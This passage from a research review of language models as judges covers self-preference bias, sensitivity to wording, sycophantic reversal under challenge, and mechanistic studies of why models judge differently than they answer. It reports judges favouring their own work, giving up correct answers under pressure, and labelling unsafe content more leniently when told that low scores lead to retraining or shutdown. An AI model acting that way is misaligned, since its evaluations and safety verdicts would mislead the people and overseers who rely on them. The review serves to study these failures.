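A ratio of 1 means no bias. On code, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for Gemma 3 27B. On simple instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1.

GPT-5 could have this ratio without misjudging most of its code. Its verdicts on code were 97% accurate overall, and a rise in mistaken passes from 0.5% to 10% would produce a ratio of 20. Its failed code also seems to have been unusually hard to spot. A majority vote of five judges from different model families mistakenly passed it four times as often as failed code from unrelated models, although GPT-5 had only one of the five votes.

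When Pombal and colleagues compared programs that the 12 judges found similarly hard to assess, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15, so difficulty does not explain all of it. But this control does not account for mistakes peculiar to GPT-5. If GPT-5 misreads a problem in the same way when writing a program and when judging it, it will pass the program even without a bias toward its own work. GPT-5 was also 12 times as likely to pass failed programs by GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as failed programs by unrelated models, so its leniency was not limited to its own work.

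Familiarity doesn't fully explain the bias either. Pombal and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.48 on code across nine open models, even among the texts with the lowest perplexity. The corresponding ratio on criteria for medical conversations was only 1.03.

Those medical criteria include matters of judgement, such as tone, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models as the standard. After adjusting for GPT-5's general strictness, they found that it scored itself 4.6 points higher than the standard did on a 100-point scale. A

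 margin that large could change the order of models in a ranking.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of nearly equal quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 requests, then paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders, and a pick counted only if it was the same both times. Yang and colleagues measured self-preference as the rate at which a judge picked its own answer minus the rate at which it picked a given answer in pairs written by other models.

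Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −23 points.

The subtraction can't completely remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes them. Their baseline counts each pair twice, with each answer in turn as the one the judge might pick. So it equals half the share of pairs in which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, whatever style the judge prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score might likewise mean that it rates its own style less highly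 than GPT-5 and Gemini do.

The direction of a model's bias can also change with the task, so a single score does not describe how a model treats its own work in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers to everyday requests, but it mistakenly passed its own failing code more often than failing code from unrelated models.

### What reduces the bias

Most of these studies already hid the models' names, so hiding names would not remove the bias they found. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that each judge of medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, although one might expect an increase. The bias in this study did not depend on labels, though Chae and colleagues found that labels can shift scores.

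Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to hide the clues in a piece of writing that reveal its author. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, explained their choices and then judged pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3's win rate was 73% by its own verdicts and 66% by the answer key. Mahbub and Feng then had a separate model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges became worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to pick them when those answers were wrong. The same changes had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, so a drop in answer quality does not explain the improvement.

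A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. When Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style, the judge picked its own wrong answers more often. They conclude that when the styles match, the judge relies on which answer it agrees with.

The judge also became more likely to identify its own answer correctly, even though the paraphrase had removed the stylistic clues. A model asked which answer it wrote may pick the one it agrees with, so the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference is weaker evidence of favouritism than it first appears. But style still affected the three stronger judges, which became more willing to accept another model's correct choice when it came with an explanation they had written.

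Studies of reasoning used different measures, which explains why their results seem contradictory. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers much less often when they reasoned before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit after correcting for difficulty. Pombal and colleagues found that setting a reasoning effort for Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its accuracy on simple instructions from 84% at its default setting to 92%, but also raised its ratio from about 1.0 to about 1.6.

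Reasoning can reduce a judge's errors without reducing its bias toward its own answers. If its rate of mistaken passes falls from 40% to 10% on its own answers and from 20% to 5% on other models' answers, the rate is still twice as high for its own.

Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models that had favoured themselves. LongCat-Flash-Chat's 70% reduction accounted for much of that average.

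Changing a judge's activations can have a much larger effect, but it may also overturn good verdicts. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, compared activations from biased and unbiased verdicts by Llama-3.1-8B and used the difference to build a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the activations while the model judges. They also built vectors by direct optimisation. Three of their four vectors reversed 97% of the cases where the model had picked its own summary but three gold judges preferred the other. The same vectors also reversed 47% to 93% of the self-picks that the gold judges considered justified. The vectors seem largely to have pushed the judge away from its own summaries regardless of quality.

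### A tilt between authors

A self-preference score measures whether a judge treats its own texts differently from other models' texts. It doesn't compare two verdicts on the same text, so it can't show that a model contradicts itself. A judge that always picked its own answer would have the strongest possible self-preference but would never reject its own work. When Qwen2.5-72B picked 86% of its losing maths answers, it was usually consistent with its earlier mistake.

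A negative score doesn't show that a model contradicts itself either. In one of Yang and colleagues' pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it. A judge could prefer Kimi's wording and still consider Claude's answer correct.

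## Experiments on how the question is worded

Experiments on wording change only how the judging model is asked for a verdict, and keep the text and its author fixed. Verdicts also vary by chance, so experimenters first need to know how often the model contradicts itself when the prompt stays the same.

### Verdicts on an identical prompt

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models judge the same material three times with identical prompts and settings. They report Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for agreement by luck:

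alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Three identical runs give 1 and random verdicts give about 0. Researchers usually want at least 0.8.

| Judge | Does the summary fit the article? | Which conversation is better, or is it a tie? |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Turning off random sampling did not make it more accurate on the summaries. It scored 79.2% without sampling, compared with an average of 79.4% for a single run with sampling and 80.6% when Haldar and Hockenmaier took the majority verdict of three runs. A judge without sampling can still assign nearly equal probabilities to different verdicts, and a trivial change to the prompt may then change which one it gives.

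Newer judges are also inconsistent. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) collected three verdicts from each judge on each maths solution. When a solution needed three approvals instead of one, the share of unaltered solutions rejected rose by 7.1 percentage points for V4-Flash and 18.2 points for Qwen3.6. These additional rejections were solutions on which the judge had given conflicting verdicts.

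Noise also affects scores that require a correct answer under every wording. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of four wordings, with independent errors, will be right on all four only 66% of the time. In tests of nine open models, *FramingQA* found that high accuracy on each wording did not guarantee consistency across wordings, but some of the inconsistency could be noise. Noise affects averages less, because random flips in opposite directions mostly cancel out over many items.

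### Yes or no, or a choice between options

A yes/no question can produce an effect that disappears when the model chooses between lettered options. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. One prompt was "Is Luna the better choice?" and another was "Luna is the better choice, right?" Parikh also asked about Willow, so that a model's preference for one name would not affect the comparison.

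Some older models said "yes" more often when the question ended in "right?". The increase was 32 points for MythoMax and 16 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter meant yes, the increases fell to 4 points and zero, respectively. Much of the apparent agreement was therefore a tendency to say the word "yes". Repeating the yes/no experiment on 91 models changed each model's result by 4 points on average, so drops this large are unlikely to be noise.

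Many newer models did the opposite and agreed less when the question ended in "right?". Of the 49 models that clearly agreed less in the yes/no version, 48 also agreed less in the version with letters.

### Asking whether an answer is right or wrong

A consistent judge that answers "yes" to "Is this correct?" should answer "no" to "Is this wrong?" Over many items, the rates of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 100%, even for a noisy judge. If a judge says "yes" to the first question for 80% of items and to the second for 35%, the total is 115%, so it said "yes" to both for at least 15% of the items.

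*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that the negative question "Is it not probable that…?" can sound like an invitation to say "yes". It therefore uses more neutral pairs, such as "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?"

Wording should not change a model's answers to moral questions either. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) presents the same action both as something a hospital should do and as something it should not do, and many models' opinions of the action changed with the wording.

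Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, note that researchers have paid little attention to such framing effects in model judges, although people rely on these judges to be stable and impartial. A question can steer a judge by naming a fault to look for. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), telling the judge to look for missing premises raised detection by 11 percentage points, but it also raised false alarms on sound reasoning from 20% to 50% and made the judge worse at finding contradictions and invented facts. If missing premises were the only fault, at least 73% of the items would need to have it for the gain in detection to outweigh the extra false alarms (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.11)).

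Rewording detailed grading instructions can also have large effects. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rewording the instructions without changing the criteria reduced accuracy on the target material by up to 27.9%. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed steady, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

### One item or several

Parikh's study also shows that a verdict can depend on whether the prompt mentions an alternative. On average, the models answered "yes" to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time when the prompt named only Luna, and 31% when it named both Luna and Willow. They answered "yes" to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. These answers needn't contradict each other, because either name could be good enough without being better than the other.

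*TrustJudge* (2025) describes judges that score one answer lower than another but prefer the lower-scored answer when they see the two side by side. Some also prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no ranking can satisfy. Noise in the individual verdicts could produce some of these cycles.

Models can also show more bias when they compare two texts than when they rate each one separately. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English and one in Standard American English. Three models rated the tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness, and the researchers took the majority of five runs. The models rated the African-American versions more negatively, and the gap widened when they saw both versions together. In other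 Llama models, however, the comparison did not consistently widen the gap.

Other items in the prompt can change a verdict even when the prompt doesn't ask for a comparison. In *Judged in Company* (2026), judges worked through batches of items in a single prompt. Replacing both the neighbouring texts and the judge's earlier verdicts on them changed 9–22% of the verdicts on the target item. Noise accounts for little of this, because the procedure reproduced the original verdict at least 97.8% of the time when the batch was unchanged on two of the tasks, grading and judging harm.

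### Telling the judge what will follow

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when the prompt describes the consequences of their verdicts. Three open models labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses ranged from refusals and harmless advice to openly harmful text. The baseline prompt did not mention consequences. The other prompts stated that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

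The largest shift came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on subtly harmful responses from the HarmBench dataset. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe in the baseline and 23.3% when high scores would lead to release. Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter.

The overall evidence is weaker than this example suggests. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points across two safety datasets, HarmBench and WildGuard, but their detailed tables show average falls of about 2.7 points on HarmBench and only 0.5 on WildGuard. They count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, including those with no change, but the tables show 46 falls, 16 rises and 10 with no change. On a third dataset of ordinary questions, judges mostly became stricter towards refusals.

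The experiment also has no measure of noise, because each judge saw each response only once per condition. If 15 of 150 verdicts flipped at random between two runs, differences of 2 or 3 points would be common. The 72 comparisons are also not independent, because each baseline run is used in three of them. A baseline that was unusually strict by chance would make all three conditions look lenient. The 9.8-point fall is harder to attribute to noise, but it is also the largest of the 72 results.

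Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 cases. They conclude that the bias does not show in the written reasoning. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "production", "permanently" and "consequence". At least one of these would probably appear somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful content, so the search may have failed.

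### "Are you sure?"

Unlike rewording the request, questioning a model's answer suggests that the answer may be wrong. Much of the research on how models respond concerns sycophancy, the tendency to seek a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as by giving up a correct answer.

In 2023, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, in *Are You Sure?*, gave ten models classification tasks and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. These are four of the models:

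| Model | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 71.4% | −35.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.9% | 79.7% | −19.7 |
| GPT-4 | 10.4% | 30.3% | −6.4 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 9.7% | 12.5% | −5.5 |

All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but they had more right answers to begin with. GPT-4 started with about 88 right answers in 100. At the rates in the table, it would change about nine of those and between three and four of the 12 wrong ones, so its accuracy would fall even if every changed wrong answer became right.

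The wording of the challenge also affected how often answers changed. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" changed 23.5% of answers, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57.3%. The second expresses disagreement, which gives the model more reason to reconsider.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in five assistants. After a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed 32% of its answers and Claude 1.3 changed 86%. In one case, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and switched to India. The results were similar for answers in which the model had stated at least 95% confidence, so low stated confidence does not explain the changes.

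Those models are now old. Parikh's experiment includes models from autumn 2026, and it suggests that newer models react differently to some forms of pressure but are not simply more independent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 points less often when the question ended in "right?" than when it was neutral, and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether Luna was the better choice, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Nearly all the models also agreed more often when the question ended in "maybe?" than when it ended in "right?".

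Parikh concludes that the newer models react to the form of the request rather than resist pressure in general. The study can't show whether either reaction makes answers more accurate, because the decisions have no right answer and a "no" may be a refusal to choose.

### The same argument as a rebuttal or in a comparison

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether models find an argument more persuasive when a user presents it as a rebuttal. Kim and Khashabi gave eight models multiple-choice questions and selected cases in which another model had reached a different answer. In the first version, the tested model gave its answer and a user then replied with the other model's full reasoning. In the second, the tested model saw both arguments together in a new prompt and chose the more accurate one.

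The table shows how often five of the models switched to the opposing answer. Whenever the first answer was wrong, the opposing one was right, so switching was the correct choice.

| Model | First answer right: rebuttal | First answer right: comparison | First answer wrong: rebuttal | First answer wrong: comparison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
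| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |

Seven of the eight models switched more often after a rebuttal, although the difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o mini switched less often. On average, the comparison reduced harmful switches by 14 points and helpful ones by 11. Much of its effect was therefore to reduce switching in general.

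The result is compatible with self-attribution bias. A model's answer may gain an advantage from appearing in the model's own turn, but the rebuttal that follows comes from a user who disagrees, and the user's influence can outweigh that advantage.

Kim and Khashabi also tried rebuttals that gave an answer with no argument. The models switched to the suggested answer 24.1% of the time when formally asked to assess "Answer: C", 53.8% when told "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", and 84.5% when told "The answer should be C". The models may have taken the last wording as an instruction and followed it without changing their assessment.

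*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that model judges comparing chatbot responses gave highly stable verdicts when asked again neutrally, but often reversed them when someone challenged them, especially by claiming authority. These reversals sometimes reduced agreement with human preferences. A judge that gives consistent verdicts across repeated runs may therefore still be easily persuaded to change them.

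### When a change of answer is reasonable

People are more likely to object to a wrong answer than to a right one, so an objection can be evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update that it justifies:

odds of being right after the objection = odds before × P(objection if right) / P(objection if wrong)

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1, and a user objects to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. An objection lowers the odds to 4 to 3, a 57% chance, so the model should be less confident but keep its answer. If the user instead objects to only 10% of right answers, an objection lowers the chance to 40%, and the model should reconsider. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work that judged models by this standard and found that they move too far towards the user's belief.

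In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, the user challenged every answer, so a challenge did not indicate which answers were wrong, but this fact was not available to the models. Similarly, "Which step is wrong?" presupposes an error, and a teacher who asks it has usually found one. It is therefore sensible for a judge to look harder for an error when asked this question, though it should still be able to reply that every step is correct.

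One way to distinguish reasonable updating from yielding is to compare how often a model abandons right answers and wrong ones. If the rates are equal, its changes do not depend on whether the answer was right. In both rebuttal studies, the models abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, so they were not merely yielding. Kim and Khashabi also had another model grade the arguments in 319 cases, and found that better rebuttals were more likely to succeed.

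But a model can pass the test without assessing the challenge. If it is less certain of its wrong answers, the same pressure on every answer will make it change more of the wrong ones than the right ones. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore examines how conformity relates to a model's uncertainty, and *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) considers only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

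A stricter test would give a model two equally confident rebuttals to the same wrong answer in separate conversations, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a different wrong answer. The model should accept the first more often than the second if it assesses the arguments, and both equally often if it merely yields.

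## Evidence from training histories and from inside the model

The experiments described so far compare models' outputs, so they don't explain why the same parameters can produce an answer and a verdict that disagree. Some researchers have looked for the cause in training, by teaching models new facts and testing along the way both how they answer and how they judge answers. Others have examined the computation that produces each output.

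### Different demands on the same parameters

A verdict can be a single token chosen from two, such as "True" or "False", while an answer may take many tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. One wrong token can make the answer wrong. If a name has five tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, it will produce the whole name only 33% of the time. The model doesn't have to produce the name when the question already contains it and asks only for a verdict.

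Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make part of this argument precise. Producing a valid statement, they point out, implicitly requires deciding which of the possible statements are valid. They turn a model into a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and they test the classifier on an even mix of valid statements and errors. For a base model, which has only learned to imitate a body of text, they prove that

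err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_c is the classifier's error rate, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after this kind of training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays, at least about 20% of the birthdays the model produces will be wrong.

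The theorem doesn't show that a model will judge better than it answers. The classifier in the theorem uses the generator's probabilities, whereas a prompted verdict comes from a separate calculation that can be either more or less accurate.

Answering and judging may also need different training text. A sentence stating that a drug cures a disease contains both names, as does a request to judge the pair, but a request for an answer contains only one. An evaluator also has to reject wrong drugs, and a sentence that gives the right drug seldom mentions which others don't work.

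### One invented fact in three phases of training

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre tracked both answering and judging as models learned new facts. They invented 150 facts, because outsiders can't tell how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data. They wrote ten training sentences for each fact and trained models from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on them, at two sizes per family, from 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training text contained only statements, with no questions.

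One invented fact is that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. After each pass through the training sentences, Davidson and colleagues asked the models what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali does, and whether some wrong candidate does. They define two scores, called utilities:

U_G = average of P(y* | x, r)

U_V = average of (1 − α) × P(yes | x, r, y*) + α × P(no | x, r, ỹ)

In this example, x is the disease, r is the relation "is cured by", y* is Hoibalbali and ỹ is a plausible wrong drug. U_G is the probability that the model produces the right answer. U_V is the probability that its verdict is right when a share α of the proposed answers are wrong. Always giving the more common verdict would score max(α, 1 − α), so Davidson and colleagues subtract that score from U_V to measure how useful the verdicts are. They mostly set α to 0.5.

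In the first phase, when the models learned the facts, all eight gave correct verdicts before they gave correct answers. At some points their verdicts were well above chance while they produced almost no correct answers. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. Training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed. Accuracy on control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, hardly changed, so the models had not simply begun to accept Hoibalbali for everything.

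Davidson and colleagues then trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce Hoibalbali collapsed, while their ability to judge it declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy. Larger models and those that had trained longer on the original facts kept more of the ability to judge.

In the third phase, the researchers took models that had learned the original fact and trained them on the same sentences, rewritten to give a different answer, here called drug B. The models began producing drug B and almost entirely stopped producing Hoibalbali. When judging answers, however, they accepted drug B but still accepted Hoibalbali too, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. No training sentence had stated that Hoibalbali was no longer the cure, and updates in ordinary text seldom state that the old answer no longer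 holds.

Asking the model for an answer and then for a verdict on it would miss this state, because the model would produce drug B and accept it. The conflict appears only when somebody also asks about Hoibalbali. Accepting both drugs is not strictly a contradiction, since a disease can have two cures, but accepting two answers would be a contradiction if only one could be correct, such as who holds an office.

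The order of learning was the same in all eight models and all six subject areas, so it probably doesn't depend on one training recipe. But the training sentences were short and repetitive, and the models learned them after their main training. The invented names may also have exaggerated the gap, because one like "Hoibalbali" is harder to spell out token by token than a common name.

### Closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

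Outside researchers can't control what commercial models learn, so Davidson and colleagues used facts that the web covers unevenly. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the verdicts, they gave the models either the true value or an altered one to judge, such as a basketball score off by up to ten points.

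The models could neither produce nor judge answers about rarely covered facts. With more coverage, they improved at judging answers before they improved at producing them, and they did both well for well-covered facts. They reached this last stage on share prices for the earliest years and on basketball scores for later years, but never fully reached it on lottery numbers.

The table averages results across the three kinds of fact. The last column, which is not from *The Future of Facts*, applies Mancoridis and Hitzig's correction to verdict accuracy, so that guessing scores 0.

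| Model | Right answers produced | True values accepted | False values rejected | Verdict accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 34% |

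Davidson and colleagues report that GPT 5.4's verdict accuracy is 28 percentage points higher than the share of right answers it produced. After the correction, the difference is 1 point for GPT 5.4 and at most 4 points for every other model except GPT 5.4 nano. A model that recognised exactly the facts it could produce, and guessed about the rest, would get similar scores, so the averages are not evidence that the models recognised facts they couldn't produce.

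However, an average can hide a gap for some facts. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced 50% of the scores, accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Its corrected verdict accuracy is 68%, still well above the 50% of scores it produced. Davidson and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob disagreeing about one of these games, with Alice right. If GPT 5.4 judges each claim independently, it will accept only Alice's 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only Bob's 2%, and both or neither in the remaining cases.

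Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium did not help the models produce more right answers. At medium effort, GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of true values, up from 71%, but rejected 43% of false ones, down from 54%. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found a clearer benefit from reasoning. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro store 95–98% of the facts it tested but fail to recall 26–34% of them directly, and only 11–12% when they reason first. However, it compared reasoning with no reasoning, rather than two levels of effort. The kind of fact may also matter, since a model is unlikely to work out a closing price from 2003 by reasoning.

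Davidson and colleagues also looked for the multi-verse state, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the given rank in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. They may have kept old facts after learning the ones that replaced them, or they may have confused similar dates. If they had kept old facts, songs from earlier weeks should cause more errors than songs from later weeks. GPT 5.4 showed this pattern, but Gemini 3 Flash made about as many errors with songs from later weeks as with songs from earlier ones.

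### Right answers that a model never gives

If a model can recognise a fact it can't produce, its activations should contain information that its answers lack. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the reference answer if it had not come up. They scored every candidate by several measures, including the probability that the model produces it, the probability that the model calls it true, and the output of a linear probe that reads the model's activations.

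The measure of knowledge is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher score. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
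| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW" as a generator, but as an evaluator it would accept both BMW and Volvo, much like the models that accepted two cures. Only the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, though its scores are all below 0.5, so it would still reject every candidate if used for yes-or-no judgments.

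In every model and for every kind of fact, the model's verdicts ranked answers better than its probabilities of producing them did, and the probe ranked them better still. The probe outperformed the best of the other scores by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

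Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. They trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions, which the prompted evaluator did not get, so some of the probe's advantage may come from this training. But the probe could not have learned from those labels who makes the Volvo B58. That information must have been in the activations, although the study doesn't show that the model ever uses it.

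### When the answer is in the prompt

The hard part of these factual questions is recalling the answer, which a model doesn't have to do when it is given an answer to judge. Models should therefore lose their advantage as evaluators when they don't have to recall anything to generate an answer either. In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) tested two models on four sets of questions about a passage included in the prompt, and had each model judge its own answers. On three of the sets, the models answered more accurately than they judged, so they would have judged more accurately by accepting every answer. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

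Bandyopadhyay also measured attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The models gave the passage three to five times less attention when judging than when answering, and gave hardly any to the answer they were judging. This may explain the poor verdicts, but doesn't prove it, because heavily weighted tokens don't always determine the output. Fine-tuning models to answer questions made them too ready to accept answers when judging, and fine-tuning them to judge made them worse at answering.

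### A check that runs before the sum is ready

Arithmetic allows a more direct test because researchers can find where a model computes a sum and where it checks one. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models had to label solutions to problems that involved adding two single-digit numbers, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", as valid or invalid. The researchers put a mistake either in the equation or in the final sentence.

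Bertolazzi and colleagues searched for the parts of each model that detect these mistakes, using a fast approximation of patching, a method that swaps activations between two versions of a text. Fewer than 0.1% of each model's connections were enough to reproduce its verdicts. Many of these connections involved what they call consistency heads, components in the lower and middle layers that respond when the digits in the equation match those in the final sentence.

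A check of this kind can't detect a mistake that appears in both the equation and the final answer. Given "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the models usually called the solution valid. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the weakest model, distinguished such solutions from correct ones in only 12% of cases, compared with about 60% when the mistake was in just one of the two places. Yet all four models always produced the right result when they had to complete the equation themselves.

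The order of the layers helps explain this. A model processes each token from the lowest layer to the highest, and linear probes could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the check had already run. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activations from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, the model's accuracy on the repeated mistakes rose by about 81 percentage points. Patching six consistency heads also changed the verdicts on these mistakes.

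These interventions show that the small models could use the correct sum in a verdict if it arrived early enough. Whether larger models check sums the same way is unknown, and few evaluators in practice judge single-digit addition. A model that writes out its reasoning may also avoid the problem, because a written sum enters the lowest layer again with the next token.

The mechanism explains why a model accepts a wrong sum that it could have computed correctly. It would also make a model more likely to accept mistakes that a solution carries through consistently, which Zhou and colleagues found hardest to catch in strong models' work. It does not explain the opposite error, in which ChatGPT answered 15 and then called 7+8=15 false.

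The result also limits a broader claim in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which proposes that evaluating an answer needs much less capacity than generating one and can rely on activations from a model's intermediate layers. This can work only if those layers already contain the information needed to judge the answer. In these small models, the intermediate layers did not yet contain the sum.

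### A signal that forms before anyone asks for a verdict

A model that rejects its own answer must be relying on something other than the preference that produced it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for that basis in Gemma 3 27B. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing the most likely token, then stated its confidence and judged each answer. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It was better at rejecting wrong answers the researchers supplied, even plausible ones, than its own.

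Kumaran and colleagues present data suggesting that verdicts do more than repeat the generator's preference. Among wrong answers, the probability of the answer predicted the verdict no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while the confidence the model had stated earlier predicted it with an AUROC of 0.74. They also argue that if verdicts only repeated the generator's preference, the model could never conclude that it was wrong, because it had chosen the answer it found most likely. This argument is less convincing, since the most likely answer can still have a low probability and deserve doubt.

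A probe did better than either, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 among wrong answers, depending on the analysis. It read the activations at the line break just after the answer, before the request for a verdict, so the model seems to form much of its verdict while reading the answer. The probe also weakly predicted (0.61) which wrong answers the model would correct, while stated confidence did not.

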